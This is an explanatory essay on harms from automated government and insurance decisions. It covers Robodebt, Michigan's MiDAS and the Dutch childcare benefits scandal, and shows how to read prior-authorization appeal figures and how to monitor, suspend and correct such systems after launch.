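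A 2020 robodebt settlement included A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the government expects to pay the money before the end of 2026 and plans a law to exempt it from tax and income tests.

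SBS News puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save. That total includes refunds of money the government had no right to collect, so not all of it is a new loss.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace old computers, cut costs and catch more fraud. Its fraud findings also came from fixed rules. The system compared claims with employers' records and, in some cases, spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt later did with annual pay. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account that the worker no longer used. If the worker didn't answer within about ten days, the system could decide by itself that the worker had committed fraud.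 The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Workers and their lawyers soon complained of accusations they couldn't understand. They sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings later that year, nearly two years after the launch. MITRE says the system wrongly accused 40,000 people and had an error rate as high as 93 per cent. It attributes many of the errors to missing records and to data the system could not convert from older sources.

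The 93 per cent comes from an early review of about 22,000 automatic findings. A fuller state review, reported by IEEE Spectrum in 2018, found that 85 per cent of 40,195 automatic findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 findings with some human involvement. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although staff may also have handled clearer cases. Even so, a 44 per cent error rate is unacceptable for accusations of fraud.

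The state said in 2017 that it had refunded about $21 million. Michigan's highest court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. That October, the state agreed to pay another $20 million, by which time some of these people had waited nine years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, working parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. After reports of organised benefit fraud in 2013, politicians wanted the tax authority to be much tougher. Officials treated small faults, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. A family that had received €9,000 could have to repay all of it because it had left a few hundred euros of its contribution unpaid.

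The tax authority did use a machine learning model, which learned from past applications to select new ones for manual checks. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the data protection regulator found that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported that officials received no explanation of why the model had selected the applications they checked.

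But the model only selected whom to check. Officials demanded full repayment under a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Some of the worst-treated families came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies, not through the model. Machine learning therefore probably had more influence on which families were harmed than on how severe the harm was.

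In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had treated parents at one agency unlawfully and should compensate them. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. As in Australia, more than two years passed before the practice changed. A parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020 and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

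Parents recognised as victims receive at least €30,000. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000, and many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses. An office that sets aside money for redress should expect its first count of victims to be too low.

Robodebt and MiDAS are useful evidence about what happens after adoption because their worst faults could occur with any kind of software. Both systems treated people's silence as evidence against them, and both made decisions much faster than anyone could correct them. But they used fixed rules, so they can't show how a learned model changes over time or how retraining strengthens a feedback loop. Fixed rules are also easier to examine. Anyone with a set of payslips could have shown by hand that averaging was wrong. If a government took 32 months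 to act on a ruling about such a simple rule, we have little reason to expect faster action when nobody can trace a model's errors to a single line of code.

### Reading appeals

Appeals are often the only outcome data an office has about its refusals, and they are easy to misread. For example, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US health programme for older and disabled people, require advance approval for many treatments. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* adds that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and that 80.7 per cent of the appeals fully or partly succeeded. These figures cover all denials,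 whether or not software recommended them.

In a group of 1,000 typical denials, that gives:

| What happened | Denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and at least partly overturned | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Never appealed | 885 |

An insurer could say that only 9.3 per cent of its denials were overturned, while a critic could say that 80.7 per cent of them were wrong. The insurer would be treating all 885 unappealed denials as correct. The critic would be assuming that 80.7 per cent of those were wrong too, which would mean about 807 wrongful denials in all. If we count every overturned denial as a mistake and every upheld one as correct, the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 93 to 978.

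As in the UnitedHealth case, people who appeal aren't a random sample of those denied. Some people don't appeal because they know the denial was fair, while others have paid for the treatment themselves. Leaving out the first group can overstate the share of denials that were wrong, and leaving out the second can understate it, so nobody can correct for the bias by guessing.

The share of denials that are appealed also varies, for reasons that may have little to do with the quality of the decisions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations* reports that 50.4 per cent of Cigna's denials were appealed in 2022, compared with 10 per cent across all insurers. If two insurers issued the same number of denials, made equally good decisions and had the same success rate on appeal, one with Cigna's appeal rate would have about five times as many denials overturned as one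 with the overall rate.

Some evidence suggests that many strong cases are never appealed. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, while KFF reports that 83.2 per cent of appeals succeeded in 2022, with similar rates in the three years before. The additional appeals seem to have done about as well as the earlier ones, so many people who narrowly decide against appealing probably have good cases too. The evidence is much weaker for people who would never consider appealing.

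A random audit can estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer picks 100 of the 885 unappealed denials at random and has doctors decide them again without seeing the original decision. If the doctors would have approved 20, the best estimate is that about 177 of the 885 were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 110 to 260. Adding the 93 successful appeals gives about 270 wrongful denials in 1,000. The insurer can also approve treatment for the 20 patients.

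The auditors should note whether each denial was wrong on the information available at the time. If an appeal succeeded because it included a doctor's letter that the insurer had never seen, the remedy is to ask for the letter earlier. The auditors should also judge each denial by the law or the medical standard, not by the insurer's own rule. Auditors who repeated Robodebt's income averaging would have confirmed nearly every debt.

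### A procedure for systems in use

An office has to arrange most of its monitoring before the launch, because some of the evidence will be impossible to recover later.

1. It should track at least one quantity that the objective omits. The benefits office could count how many refused claimants apply again within two months. In Robodebt, the share of people who had replied to their letters would have been an obvious choice, since the scheme raised debts against those who hadn't.

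2. It should keep a random comparison group where the law allows. Randomly giving some people worse treatment may be unlawful, but an office can usually defend giving some people a more careful decision. It could send 100 of each month's recommended refusals to caseworkers who decide them from scratch. At two hours each, this takes 200 hours a month, much less than the 550 hours that software saved each day in the earlier example.

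3. It should log every override and successful appeal with the reason, and have someone read the reasons together. Thirty overrides that mention weekly pay point to one fault in the software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and a system to bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials.

4. It should set a threshold for suspension. Suppose the office stops automatic refusals in any month when more than 10 of the 100 randomly checked refusals are wrong. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, it will stop needlessly in about one month in 90. If the rate is 20 per cent, it will almost certainly stop in the first month.

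5. It should keep the staff and records it needs to return to the old process. That includes the original evidence and a note of which version of the software decided each case. Michigan's agency cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS. Robodebt's planners expected people to do almost everything online, and the department later had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries.

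The person who applies the threshold should not be responsible for meeting a savings target. She needs the authority to halt the system, for the same reasons a reviewer needs the authority to halt a single decision. The office should also decide what has to change before the system can restart. Between February and August 2017, Robodebt's managers suspended averaging for some unfinished reviews, then resumed it without settling whether it was lawful. A new name or a better website doesn't count as a correction if the rule stays the same. Services Australia lists four names for versions of Robodebt that ran between 2015 and 2019.

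After a suspension, the office should find everyone affected by the same fault and correct their cases without waiting for them to apply. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set home care hours for people with disabilities and miscalculated them for more than 19 per cent of those people. Despite continuing complaints, neither the agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann recommends that organizations run their own complaints procedures with human review, because only some people can afford to go to court.

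Even a good complaints procedure helps only the people who use it. Australia's refunds went to about 381,000 people, while the 2026 settlement covers about 125,000 registered claimants. Eligibility rules may explain some of the difference, but requiring people to register, like relying on appeals, leaves out those who don't come forward.

### Decisions that cannot be reversed

Refunding a wrongful debt doesn't undo all the harm it caused. The inquiry into Robodebt heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they were pursued for debts under the scheme, and it knew of a third death that seemed to result from one of the scheme's letters. In the Netherlands, the authorities placed about 2,000 children of affected parents in care over several years. Some of those placements may have had nothing to do with the benefits, but repaying the parents can't restore the years their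 children spent away from home.

Monitoring detects harm only after someone has been harmed, but an office can limit how many more people are affected. The number exposed to a fault is roughly the number of decisions made per week multiplied by the weeks it takes to notice the fault and stop. In September 2016, Robodebt went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. If noticing and stopping a fault takes 13 weeks, sending 20,000 letters a week exposes 260,000 people, while sending 1,000 a week would expose 13,000.

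An office can often delay the effect of a decision even when it can't delay the decision. The Royal Commission recommended that staff not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. The same approach could apply to stopping a benefit. Suppose 100 people each receive $500 a month, the software recommends stopping all their payments, and 20 of the recommendations are wrong. Paying everyone for one more month while staff review the cases costs $50,000, of which $40,000 goes to people who don't qualify. Stopping the payments immediately leaves 20 eligible people without that month's payment.

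The extra month also creates a risk that people who don't qualify will have to repay money they have already spent. The office could reduce that risk by telling recipients clearly that the payment is provisional, or by not recovering that month's money.

If a hospital has to choose today which patient gets the last intensive care bed, an audit next month will help only future patients. In such urgent cases, a qualified person needs to decide before anyone acts, considering the patient's condition as well as the software's score. Most letters about money are less urgent, so an office that receives no reply can phone before treating silence as an answer.
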